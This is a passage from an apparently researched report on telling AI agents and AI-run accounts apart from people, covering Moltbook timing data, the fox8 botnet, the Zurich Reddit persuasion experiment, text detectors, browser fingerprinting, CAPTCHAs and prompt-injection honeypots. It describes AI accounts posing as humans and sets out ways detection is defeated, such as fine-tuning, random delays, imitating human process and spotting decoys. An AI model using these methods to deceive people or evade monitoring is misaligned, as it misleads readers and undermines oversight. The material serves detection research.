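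The results for shorter periods fit this explanation. Li found that 47.9% of accounts were regular from February 3 to 6 and 39.3% from February 7 to 10, compared with 15.3% over the full two weeks. The shutdown can't fully explain the difference, since a longer record also gives ordinary irregularities more time to appear. The share was only 9.2% from January 30 to February 2, when a gap lasting until February 3 would not yet have ended.

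Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li gives it as 44 hours but dates it from 17:35 on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3, which is about 68 hours. It would be 44 hours if it started on February 1, the date in the paper's introduction. Li also counts 101 comments by four accounts on February 2, so the site can't have been completely inactive. If the gap was 68 hours, the coefficient in the example with twenty regular gaps rises to 1.9.

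An investigator can avoid much of this problem by calculating the coefficient separately for the periods before and after a known outage. The median gap is also a useful check, because one long pause barely affects it. In the example, it stays at exactly four hours.

### Irregular accounts at machine speed

An agent's timing can be irregular even when nothing goes wrong. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active Moltbook accounts that were still running near the end of a 40-day period, and found that 99 had coefficients well above 0.7, its threshold for irregular timing. But half of each account's gaps were shorter than four minutes, and for many accounts half were shorter than one minute. The busiest account made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person can type.

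This is because these accounts worked in bursts. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and publishes five comments two seconds apart. It repeats the same cycle exactly, but each cycle has four gaps of two seconds and one of almost half an hour, so the coefficient of variation is about 2.

These results show that irregular timing is compatible with full automation, so it is poor evidence that a person was prompting an account. They don't show that Li mislabelled the same accounts, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, used a lower threshold and chose exceptionally busy accounts.

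The two studies also describe different schedules. Li gives four hours as the minimum interval between checks of Moltbook, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say that OpenClaw's timer runs every 30 minutes by default and quote instructions for agents to check Moltbook that often. Both may be right for different dates, because the platform changed its instructions six times in the 40 days. Operators can also set their own intervals. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its Moltbook agents every 20 minutes and restarted sessions by hand after server problems or rate limits. The agents' timing could therefore show human intervention even though nobody had told them what to post.

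The interval between wake-ups wouldn't affect the coefficient if agents posted every time they woke, because the coefficient measures only how even the gaps between posts are. But an agent may wake and decide not to post. If it posts at a fraction *p* of its wake-ups, chosen at random, the coefficient is √(1 − *p*), so it must post at more than three-quarters of them to fall below Li's limit of 0.5. The accounts that Li labelled autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. At that rate, an agent that woke every 30 minutes would post at about 24% of its wake-ups and have a coefficient of about 0.87. Li would label it ambiguous even if no human ever intervened.

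*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) lists other reasons an agent's timing may be irregular. Another user may mention the agent, a laptop may shut down, or the operator may run out of paid tokens. Lewis concludes that regular timing can establish that an account is automated, but irregular timing is only weak evidence of a human author.

Lewis therefore looked for accounts that published faster than a person could. One, called eudaemon_0, wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven calendar days, and 19% of the gaps between its comments were shorter than a second. It once published two comments, of 704 and 763 characters, less than a millisecond apart. Moltbook later briefly suspended the account for failing a test meant to keep people out.

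Such timing rules out a person typing each comment into the site as it appeared. Lewis argues that it also rules out a person controlling the account, but a person could have prepared the comments with a chatbot and published them in a batch, or told an agent what to argue. Speed also doesn't prove that a language model was involved, because a simple script can publish stored text just as quickly. The same caution applies to fast clicks in a browser session and fast commands in an intrusion.

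### Who wrote Moltbook's posts

The dispute over Moltbook began with posts in which agents seemed to claim consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism and declare hostility to humanity. There were good reasons to doubt these posts, some of which Li collects from other investigators. The exposed database let people post as any agent. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several famous screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

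Li also found the first account to post on each of six popular themes, and none was clearly autonomous. Three (on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency) had irregular timing, one was ambiguous, and two couldn't be classified from their own posts.

This pattern could easily arise by chance. Of the classified accounts, 54.8% were irregular. Four accounts picked at random would include at least three irregular ones about 39% of the time and no autonomous ones about 51% of the time. The pattern would therefore be weak evidence of human authorship even if every timing label were correct.

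Li also found that most of the themes became less common after the restart. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, which Li attributes to people no longer promoting them. But "my human", agents' phrase for their owners, also became about a quarter as common, and Li traces that phrase to the site's own suggestions for posts. Topics can also lose popularity even if nobody had been promoting them.

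There is some evidence for the opposite view. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the writer Scott Alexander connected an agent to the site and found that its posts read much like the others. Alexander also pointed out that copies of Claude, the Anthropic model behind many Moltbook agents, tend to drift into discussing consciousness when they talk to one another, so an agent could have started that theme without a person choosing it. This weakens Li's argument that the first post was too sophisticated for an agent to have written unaided, though it doesn't establish who wrote it.

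The evidence of human control is strongest for the spam. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of the total in Li's first dataset, almost entirely on February 5. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent accounts would be unlikely to comment so close together repeatedly, so a shared script or controller is a good explanation. Li first attributed all four accounts to one person, but their comments turned out to be more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and the later version of the paper allows for several operators.

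For most accounts, the dispute over whether they run themselves remains unresolved. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 61 days and about 93% of Moltbook's posts, but reports that it can't determine whether a given account is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. Moltbook didn't verify this, and public timestamps can't establish it.

### Automation without autonomy

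Timing can show that a program was running an account, but it is much weaker evidence that the program decided what to do. A person may have written every post in advance and set a timer to publish them. Even an agent's schedule usually comes from its operator. *When Agents Talk* describes operators writing configuration files, including HEARTBEAT.md, which lists the tasks an agent carries out each time it wakes. An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals can still be promoting exactly what its operator told it to promote.

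Irregular timing is just as ambiguous. A person may have been giving instructions, but the agent may also have been answering mentions, working in bursts or recovering from a crash. Before interpreting a high coefficient, an investigator should separate replies from actions the account started itself, remove known outages and check how quickly the account acts within each burst.

To judge autonomy, an investigator needs a record of what the operator told the agent and when. For MJ Rathbun, that record would consist of the operator's messages during the first eight hours of the run and the edit history of SOUL.md. Shambaugh asked for the file's edit history, but the operator published only one version.

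## Finding AI-run accounts on social platforms

Accounts on Moltbook claim to be agents, but on most other platforms an AI-run account presents itself as a person, often with a photo and a life story. Researchers, forum moderators and ordinary readers can judge the account only by what is public. The platform's staff can also see how people sign up, log in and pay.

| Evidence | Who sees it | What it can reveal | Innocent explanation |
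|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images | Anyone | A model's habits, or a refusal posted by mistake | A person polished a post with a chatbot |
| Profile | Anyone | A stolen photo, a very new account | A shy newcomer |
| Followers, replies, shared links | Anyone able to collect them in bulk | Accounts that act as a group | Friends, fans or campaigners |
| Posting times | Anyone | A timer or a burst | A scheduling tool |
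| Devices and internet addresses | The platform | Many accounts run from one place | A household, a university or a shared VPN |
| Sign-up and payment details | The platform | One person or company behind several accounts | An agency that manages its clients' accounts |

A platform's private records are strong evidence of who controls an account but weak evidence of who writes its posts. Someone who writes every post and someone who pastes in posts from ChatGPT can have identical sign-up records.

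### Fox8, a network that gave itself away

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes fox8, an early example of a network of AI-run Twitter accounts. Yang and Menczer found the network because it had posted ChatGPT's refusals, which often included the phrase "as an AI language model". A program that posts ChatGPT's replies without checking them will post the refusals too. Yang and Menczer searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output, so the phrase alone would have been a poor test for AI-run accounts.

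Some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three websites, one of which was fox8.news. The three sites shared an IP address and had registration dates within two days of each other. Yang and Menczer then found all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three. These accounts had posted 1,205 tweets that revealed their use of ChatGPT. Refusals to write something harmful made up 81% of these tweets, and statements that ChatGPT couldn't do a task, such as opening a tweet, made up 12%.

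The counts imply that every account in the sample had posted the phrase at least once. The network may have been larger, since this search couldn't find accounts that never posted it. A simple word filter that blocked posts containing the phrase would have hidden every account from this search.

### Four months on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a more careful operation on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system generated 16 replies to each post it chose, had a language model pick the best in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner from an account that posed as an ordinary user. Some replies drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed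 from the poster's history. Others came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had changed someone's mind. A researcher reviewed every comment, so the accounts weren't fully autonomous.

The bots' posting volume and reply speed would not have looked unusual. They posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the archive moderators later released contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The team used 34 accounts, so on the higher count each posted about 52 comments in four months, or one every two or three days. The system also waited a random time of between ten minutes and three hours before replying.

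The experiment became known only because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators on March 17, 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the forum on April 26, in a post reproduced as CMV Mod Team (2025), *META*. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company had not known about it either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

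Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts used in the experiment. Reddit had already removed some of them when the researchers gave the moderators a list of the accounts, so it probably caught some during the experiment. The moderators say only that Reddit removed the accounts for breaching its terms of service. Reddit may have recognised the accounts as fake without recognising that the comments were AI-written.

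The Zurich team reported that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. This is limited evidence that the comments fooled everyone, because readers may have had doubts and kept quiet, especially since the forum's Rule 3 seems to restrict accusing others of using AI. In their announcement, the moderators had to explain that the rule didn't apply to discussion of these accounts.

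Readers could have compared the stories each account told about itself. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 657 of the released comments, about 20 per account, claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a traumatic experience. An account that claims several incompatible identities is worth investigating, although people also invent stories.

### Text detectors on short posts

Half of the released Zurich comments were longer than 226 words. Many social posts contain only a sentence or two, so a text detector has much less text to analyze. These detectors use the same methods as code detectors.

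Those that use probabilities usually average a score over all the tokens, and an average of a few tokens varies more than an average of many. Suppose an investigator sets a threshold on human texts of *n*₀ tokens. On human texts of *n* tokens,

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*z*√(*n*/*n*₀)),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the average human score at the original length, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution below *x*. For a false positive rate of 5%, *z* is 1.645. On texts a quarter as long, the threshold is only 0.82 standard deviations above average, and the rate rises to 21%.

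*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) derived this formula and tested it on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length, which was true of Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models. A Binoculars threshold set on 200-token passages wrongly flagged 29% of ten-token human passages. For a simpler detector, the average score fell as passages got longer, so a threshold set the same way wrongly flagged only 1% of short human passages but missed nearly all short AI passages.

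With a separate threshold for each passage length to keep the false positive rate near 5%, Binoculars detected 59% of AI passages of 200 tokens but only 11% of those of ten tokens. If AI wrote 5% of the posts on a platform, about 38% of the flagged 200-token posts would be AI-written, compared with about 10% of the flagged ten-token posts.

Operators can make detection harder still by training the model on real posts. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, had GPT-4o write tweets on 11 controversial topics and mixed them with equal numbers of human tweets. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 real tweets and repeated the test. Fine-tuning cost at most $26 per model.

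| Who or what judged the tweets | Accuracy on ordinary GPT-4o | Accuracy on fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, and even the 71.6% is optimistic because an investigator rarely has labelled examples from the operator's private model to train a detector on. A detector trained on tweets by ordinary GPT-4o scored only 50.5% on tweets by the fine-tuned version.

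Results on real accounts have also been poor. Yang and Menczer averaged the scores that OpenAI's text classifier gave to each account's tweets. With the best threshold, this method reached an F1 of 0.84 on a set with equal numbers of fox8 and human accounts. The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the 250 had posted just one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" both scored above the threshold.

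### Who gets wrongly flagged

False positives are a particular risk for people writing in a second language. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on English-exam essays by Chinese students, in which one detector flagged nearly 98% as AI-written. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. False positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on how highly a model ranked each word. After a native speaker edited the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 25% to 32% while MAGE's fell from 17% to 8%, so better English doesn't reliably protect a writer from being flagged.

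These manuscripts were much longer than social posts, so the rates may not carry over. One of the 13 detectors, based on RoBERTa, flagged 93% of the manuscripts. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a RoBERTa detector from OpenAI flagged only 1.7% of 59,947 Reddit posts, with rates of 1.9% for people who were probably autistic and 1.5% for others. But a low false positive rate doesn't make a detector useful. When Dawkins and colleagues ran OpenAI's RoBERTa detector on ordinary GPT-4o's tweets without retraining it, its accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing.

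An investigator should measure a detector's false positive rate on posts of similar length by similar writers on the same platform, preferably posts written before ChatGPT's release. A threshold that worked on benchmark text can flag too much human writing on real web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set a threshold to flag 1% of human text, but in a set of web pages meant to contain human writing, that threshold flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones.

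### Detectors that judge the whole account

Social-bot detectors learn from labelled examples too, but they also use an account's profile, connections and activity. Botometer, one of the best known, used more than 1,000 features. It was trained before ChatGPT's release and detected almost none of the fox8 accounts.

An account's history is harder to fake than its text. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.977 on 2,432 Twitter accounts for a detector that used features such as account age and follower counts, compared with 0.830 for one that used only text. The first detector's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of the human accounts. But the test was easier than most real cases. Twitter had verified 46% of the human accounts and only 1% of the bots, so many of the humans were probably public figures. The bots were also of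 an older kind, and Katyal only simulated the effect of a language model rewriting their posts. Operators can also buy or steal old accounts, and most accounts in the fox8 botnet were more than seven years old.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested accounts driven by language models in *TRACE-Bot*. Their detector combines profile details and text-detector scores with a measure of how repetitive the account's activity is. To get this measure, it writes the account's sequence of original posts, reposts and replies as a string of letters, then compresses the string like a computer file. Repetitive activity compresses to a smaller size.

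TRACE-Bot was 98.5% accurate on a dataset of fox8 and human accounts, and 97.5% accurate on simulated accounts. The first figure has a serious weakness because Yang and Menczer took the human accounts from datasets collected years before ChatGPT, while the fox8 tweets were recent. A detector could have separated the two groups partly by the period they came from.

### What a group of accounts can reveal

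A slightly high score is weak evidence for one account but can be strong evidence for a group. The fox8 accounts averaged 57.7 on OpenAI's classifier, while the human accounts averaged 48.6, with a standard deviation of 9.7. If human scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in six would score 57.7 or more. But the average score of 100 unrelated people would have a standard deviation of only 9.7/√100, or 0.97, so an average of 57.7 would be more than nine standard deviations above the human mean.

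This works only if the investigator chose the group for a reason other than its members' scores. Otherwise, the investigator may have just collected the highest-scoring people. Even in a group chosen for another reason, a shared habit such as writing very short posts could raise the whole group's score without any AI.

Coordination analysis finds groups of accounts that act together. The investigator picks actions that unrelated accounts rarely share, such as linking to an obscure website or posting the same image within seconds, and counts how often each pair of accounts shares them. The investigator then connects the pairs that do so unusually often and looks for clusters. Fans and campaigners also act together, so investigators should compare suspected accounts with those of people who have similar interests. In their study of the fox8 network, Yang and Menczer used a comparison group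 of outside accounts that had also posted ChatGPT's phrase. The chance that a fox8 account had replied to a given other member was 0.2%, about 12 times the rate in the comparison group.

The number of followers each account had within the network also varied suspiciously little, averaging about 14 with a standard deviation of only 5. Follower counts normally vary much more widely. A program that assigned follows would explain the uniformity.

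Such patterns are evidence of common control, but not of AI authorship. A paid team working from a script, or a simple program that reposts text written by people, could produce the same clusters. For fox8, the shared websites and follows connected the accounts, but the refusals they posted showed that ChatGPT was involved. Similar wording has also become weaker evidence of common control, because two unrelated operators may give the same model similar instructions.

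The Zurich accounts would probably have been hard to detect through coordination analysis. Their 1,532 released comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never commented in the same thread. Reddit could have looked for shared devices or IP addresses, but would have found them only if the researchers had carelessly reused them across accounts.

### The evidence behind a takedown

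An AI company can sometimes determine authorship directly, because it has the requests and the model's replies. OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes requests for social media posts and for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. The operators used invented personas, including Chinese immigrants to the United States. They also asked ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid exposure.

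OpenAI could match some of its model's output to posts on X. Such a match is much better evidence of AI authorship than any detector score, and the work reports are good evidence that people were directing the activity. Readers on X would have seen only the posts. OpenAI's logs are less useful for connecting one operation to another. An X account that posted a cartoon made with ChatGPT had also shared images previously posted by an older network, but OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

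Even an AI company's logs may show that an account is run partly by AI and partly by people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam from Cambodia in which people prompted ChatGPT by hand for some of the work and used an automated chatbot for the rest. Outsiders can't inspect the logs, so they have to trust the company's description of them. If the operator runs an openly available model on a private computer, no AI company has logs to check.

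## Observing and testing live web sessions

OpenAI could match posts on X to ChatGPT's output because it held the model's logs. A website has no such logs, but it can record a visitor's every click and key press to the nearest millisecond if recording is already on when the visitor arrives.

### What a website can record

Before a site sends a page, it receives the visitor's internet address and the opening message of the encrypted connection (the TLS handshake), which lists the encryption methods the visitor's software supports. Programs send different lists in different orders, so the message can expose software that falsely identifies itself as Chrome. Each request also includes headers with details such as the browser's name, version and preferred language.

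Once the page loads, a script can read the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores from the browser. Together, such details make up a browser fingerprint. The script can also log behaviour, including mouse positions, scrolling, clicks and when each key is pressed and released.

A person moves the mouse along a curved path, scrolls while reading and types unevenly. A browsing agent works in rounds, as Copilot does. In each round, the software around the model, called the harness, sends the model a screenshot or the page's code. The model reasons about this and chooses an action, which the harness carries out. The site therefore tends to record a pause followed by a nearly instant action. The harness can also click without moving a pointer and fill in a box without pressing keys.

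### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, compared seven browsing agents with people on a website built for the purpose. Both groups booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. Each agent completed 1,000 sessions, and 56 undergraduates supplied 546. The researchers then trained an XGBoost classifier, also called FP-Agent, to decide whether a session came from a person or from one of the seven agents.

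Classification using browser properties alone gave an F1 of 0.82. Most of the errors were mix-ups among three agents that ran in ordinary browsers on the researchers' own computers: OpenAI's Atlas, Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use. All three had identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac. Behaviour alone gave an F1 of 0.9994, and combining behaviour with browser properties gave a perfect score.

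Typing was one of the clearest differences:

| Agent | How it entered text |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted it with Ctrl+V, even when its browser claimed to be on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V |
| Atlas and Comet | Triggered a paste directly |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled the box in one step; when told to type, left under 1 millisecond between keys |
| Browser Use | Pressed keys about 5 milliseconds apart |
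| Skyvern | Pressed keys about 10 milliseconds apart, but only for the last 20 characters of a long text |
| Manus | Pressed keys about 1.4 milliseconds apart and held each for about 53 |

A typist working at 100 words a minute presses a key about every 120 milliseconds. The students' typing rhythm varied far more than any agent's, and they often pressed one key before releasing the last. Every agent's pointer appeared where the agent clicked, without moving there continuously.

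The paper doesn't give a separate false positive rate for people, but one can be estimated from the scores. The test used a fifth of the data, or about 1,500 sessions, and a single confusion between two agents would produce the F1 of 0.9994. That would mean no errors on about 109 human sessions. With a sample of that size, the false positive rate could still be as high as 2.7% at the 95% confidence level. If agents made 1% of the visits to a site, nearly three-quarters of the visits flagged by a detector with that rate would be human. The uncertainty is probably greater, because each student contributed several sessions.

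When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties brought the score back above 0.93. However, those properties came from the same machines in training and testing, so the classifier may have partly been recognising the researchers' computers. An agent under investigation would usually run on a different computer.

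FP-Agent also needs time to observe a session. Its accuracy from behaviour alone levelled off after about three minutes, by which point most of the agents had finished their task. When browser properties were included, it levelled off after about one minute.

The researchers also protected the site with free bot controls from Cloudflare, a website security company. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, while FP-Agent recognised all seven agents. The comparison favours FP-Agent, which had trained on sessions by the same agents on the same site. Cloudflare's controls mostly target AI services that identify themselves, which is probably why they blocked Manus. The result is good evidence that a site can't rely on such controls to find agents, but it doesn't show how FP-Agent would perform on Cloudflare's ordinary traffic.

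### Evidence from several layers

Two other studies tested the layers separately. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,383 visits by people, older kinds of bot and six web agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recorded 30 runs each by six agents and three traditional crawlers, plus 30 human sessions. The table gives the share of visits that each study's classifier attributed correctly.

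| Evidence used | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address and network | 60% | |
| Encrypted connection | 45% | 77% |
| Request headers | | 82% |
| Browser properties, including headers | 93% | |
| Timing of requests | | 86% |
| Behaviour on the page | | 100% |
| All layers tested | 99% | 100% |

The 93% for browser properties seems to contradict FP-Agent's weaker result. One likely reason is that Fayolle and colleagues recorded more details, such as which permissions the browser would grant. Many of their agents also ran in the cloud, where a fixed set-up is easy to recognise. For example, ChatGPT Agent always reported the same unusual screen size and 13 processor cores. In both studies, cloud agents had distinctive set-ups, and agents on a user's own computer inherited many of that computer's properties.

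A household internet address is poor evidence that a person was browsing. Agents running on a user's computer share the user's address. Two of the cloud services, Skyvern and Browser Use, each sent visits through more than 30 networks, mostly from addresses that looked like home connections.

The perfect score for behaviour in Kang and colleagues' study is partly due to the design of their site. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and only two of the six agents, AutoGen and Browser Use, clicked it. Four agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. The classifier could use which pages a visitor had reached, so these differences could help it tell the agents apart. Agents may not differ as clearly on an ordinary shop or forum.

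The same agent can also behave differently from one study to the next. Skyvern produced key presses in the FP-Agent tests but not when it filled in boxes on Kang and colleagues' site. Claude for Chrome filled boxes in one step, whereas the version of Claude in the other study typed each character and moved the mouse between clicks. An investigator therefore needs comparison sessions from the same version of the agent, not just the same product.

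Kang and colleagues suggest that the timing of requests reflects the design of the agent system more than the type of agent, and that it may shift with the task or website. Their set-up supports the first point. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran on GPT-5.4-mini but had different timing patterns, so something other than the model must have caused the differences. Timing was also the worst way to recognise people, with an F1 of 0.54 for the human sessions.

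### Which model is behind the agent

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in the same harness. The models answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon, with two sets of tasks on each site. A script recorded what the models did and when. The researchers used 41 features of these records to identify the model, ignoring addresses, headers and browser properties.

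The average F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The 96% in the paper's abstract is the score for the most recognisable model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. The most informative features were about timing, such as how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. Timing can therefore help identify a model, as long as the harness stays the same.

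The scores dropped quickly when conditions changed:

| Training and test data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Same set of tasks | 0.73–0.79 |
| Another set of tasks on the same site | 0.41–0.56 |
| The other site | 0.26–0.30 |
| Another harness | Near guessing |

In a smaller test with six models, training on both harnesses brought the F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. An investigator who knows the harness could therefore record candidate models using it on the same website. But when the researchers told the models to follow a fixed browsing procedure on one set of shopping tasks, the F1 of a classifier trained on the original prompts fell from 0.92 to 0.44. Random delays also worsened the original classifier's performance. Training on the altered sessions largely restored performance in both cases, but an investigator could do this only by guessing what the operator had changed.

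Lugoloobi and colleagues also left each model out of training in turn, to test whether the classifier could identify it as unknown. The AUC was above 0.60 for most models and reached 0.84 at best. Seed-2.0-Lite, which the classifier identified easily when it was included in training, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. The classifier usually mistook it for one of the models it had been trained on. The study included no human sessions either, so, as with code, an investigator first needs other evidence that the visitor is an agent.

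### The right answer by a different route

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Passing one is now weak evidence that a visitor is human. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence on the decoy sites, including a CAPTCHA that stopped most of the other agents. Claude for Chrome did so only when it used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

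*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) examines how visitors solve a puzzle as well as whether they succeed. Its collection of 30 tasks, called CogCAPTCHA30, comes mostly from cognitive psychology and covers memory, perception, planning and decisions. Each task takes less than a minute. For example, in the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards with different risks. The result is the player's winnings, while the process includes how often the player stays with a deck after a win or leaves it after a loss.

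The researchers kept data from 97 people recruited online and ran each of three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, through all the tasks 50 times. On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' results didn't differ significantly from people's. On those tasks, a classifier given only the results averaged an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while one given the process averaged 0.88. In the CAPTCHA tasks, for instance, people and agents were about equally accurate but clicked the squares in different orders.

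An AUC of 0.88 is still modest for judging one visitor from one task. If the scores of people and agents follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of people would catch only about half the agents. Combining several tasks should work better but would take more of every visitor's time.

Rmus and colleagues then trained models to imitate people on three of the tasks. One method taught a model to predict each human choice. The other also rewarded the model for matching human averages on the process measures, such as how often people stay with a winning deck. The table shows how often a classifier judged the models' sessions to be human.

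| What the classifier examined | Trained on choices | Also trained on process |
|---|---|---|
| Measures used in training | 42% | 66% |
| Other measures of the same task | 34% | 39% |
| A different task | 17% | 20% |

The largest model trained on process passed as human in 90.5% of sessions when the classifier used the measures the model had trained on, while ordinary models passed in at most 20%. On a different task, the training brought little or no benefit. A site would therefore have to keep its measures secret or change the tasks often. Three of the paper's four authors work for the company Proof of Human, which has an obvious interest in tests of this kind. The ordinary models date from 2025, and newer ones might behave more like people.

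### Decoy sites and decoy servers

Unlike psychological tasks, which interrupt visitors, decoys can test them covertly. Decoys include honeysites, which are websites built to study their visitors, and honeypots, which are computers or services set up to attract intruders. Genuine customers have no reason to visit either, so fewer innocent people are tested.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early honeypot for AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes it as a deliberately vulnerable server containing prompt injections, which are text written to make a language model follow new instructions. A conventional attack program would ignore this text, but an agent might obey it. A person could also follow the instructions, so the honeypot checked the timing of the replies too.

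The trial recorded 8,130,731 attempts in about three months and found eight potential agents. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* listed 16,629,593 interactions in its latest count, from December 2025. Fourteen passed the prompt-injection test, and three of those also passed the timing test. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents.

These figures are a minimum for the agents that reached the server, because an agent that ignored the injected text would have counted as an ordinary attack. Newer models increasingly resist such text. Agents can also recognise decoys. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, cite a test in which a hacking agent correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions listed the clues to look for, and 19% when they didn't.

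Their own decoys don't need the agent to obey injected text. One offers passwords and keys that an intruder would want, but only after the agent names its model and writes a record of the change it is making. The researchers compare the wording of the record with samples from known models. The decoy also identifies the harness from its behavior. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model, so an agent that tries to log in with a masked password reveals that it is using one of them. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply and whether they send several requests at once.

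Pasquini and colleagues measure how revealing a request is by how much two agents' answers to it differ. If agents *A* and *B* give answer *x* with probabilities *A*(*x*) and *B*(*x*), the difference is

*d* = ½ Σ |*A*(*x*) − *B*(*x*)|,

added up over all possible answers. It is 0 if the agents answer alike and 1 if their answers never overlap. Suppose that one agent tries the username "admin" 70% of the time and "root" 30%, while another tries each half the time. Then *d* is 0.2. If both agents are equally likely to be the visitor, the best possible guess from one login is right (1 + *d*)/2, or 60%, of the time. A written explanation can differ in many more ways than a username, so it usually reveals more.

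With two of these decoys, the researchers correctly identified the model from 15 candidates 90% to 92% of the time. In a separate test, they correctly identified the harness from four candidates 92% of the time. The method uses the name the agent gives if it looks valid, and otherwise uses the agent's writing. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped. The method chooses from a fixed list, which may not include the true model.

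### People who resemble agents

The human data in all this research is limited. FP-Agent's 56 human participants were students at one university. Kang and colleagues' 30 participants all used the same laptop, belonging to the researchers, so the network evidence that seemed to indicate a human user may have indicated that laptop instead. Fayolle and colleagues made the human visits in their study themselves, from two computers.

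Such samples are unlikely to include many people who use assistive technology. Someone who navigates by keyboard or with a screen reader may never move a mouse, and dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once. Password managers and browser autofill also insert text all at once, whoever is using them. A detector can misclassify any of this as Claude filling in a form field. A site that blocks visitors on this evidence could shut out disabled people, so it needs to test the detector with them first and offer another way to get access.

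Even a correctly detected agent may be doing nothing improper. A person can ask an agent to book a train ticket, and some site owners will want to allow that. The person may also log in by hand, let the agent fill in a form and then take over to pay. Each session in these studies was run entirely by a person or entirely by an agent, so the scores don't measure how well a detector would find such handovers. An investigator should date each stretch of agent-like behaviour instead of labelling the whole session, because a dispute about a payment depends on who was acting when it went through.

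Recording behaviour in this detail also intrudes on the privacy of everyone else on the site. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people which estimated that users lose 78% to 85% of their anonymity in the first minute of a browsing session. A site can reduce the intrusion by storing when keys were pressed but not which keys, and by deleting records it no longer needs.

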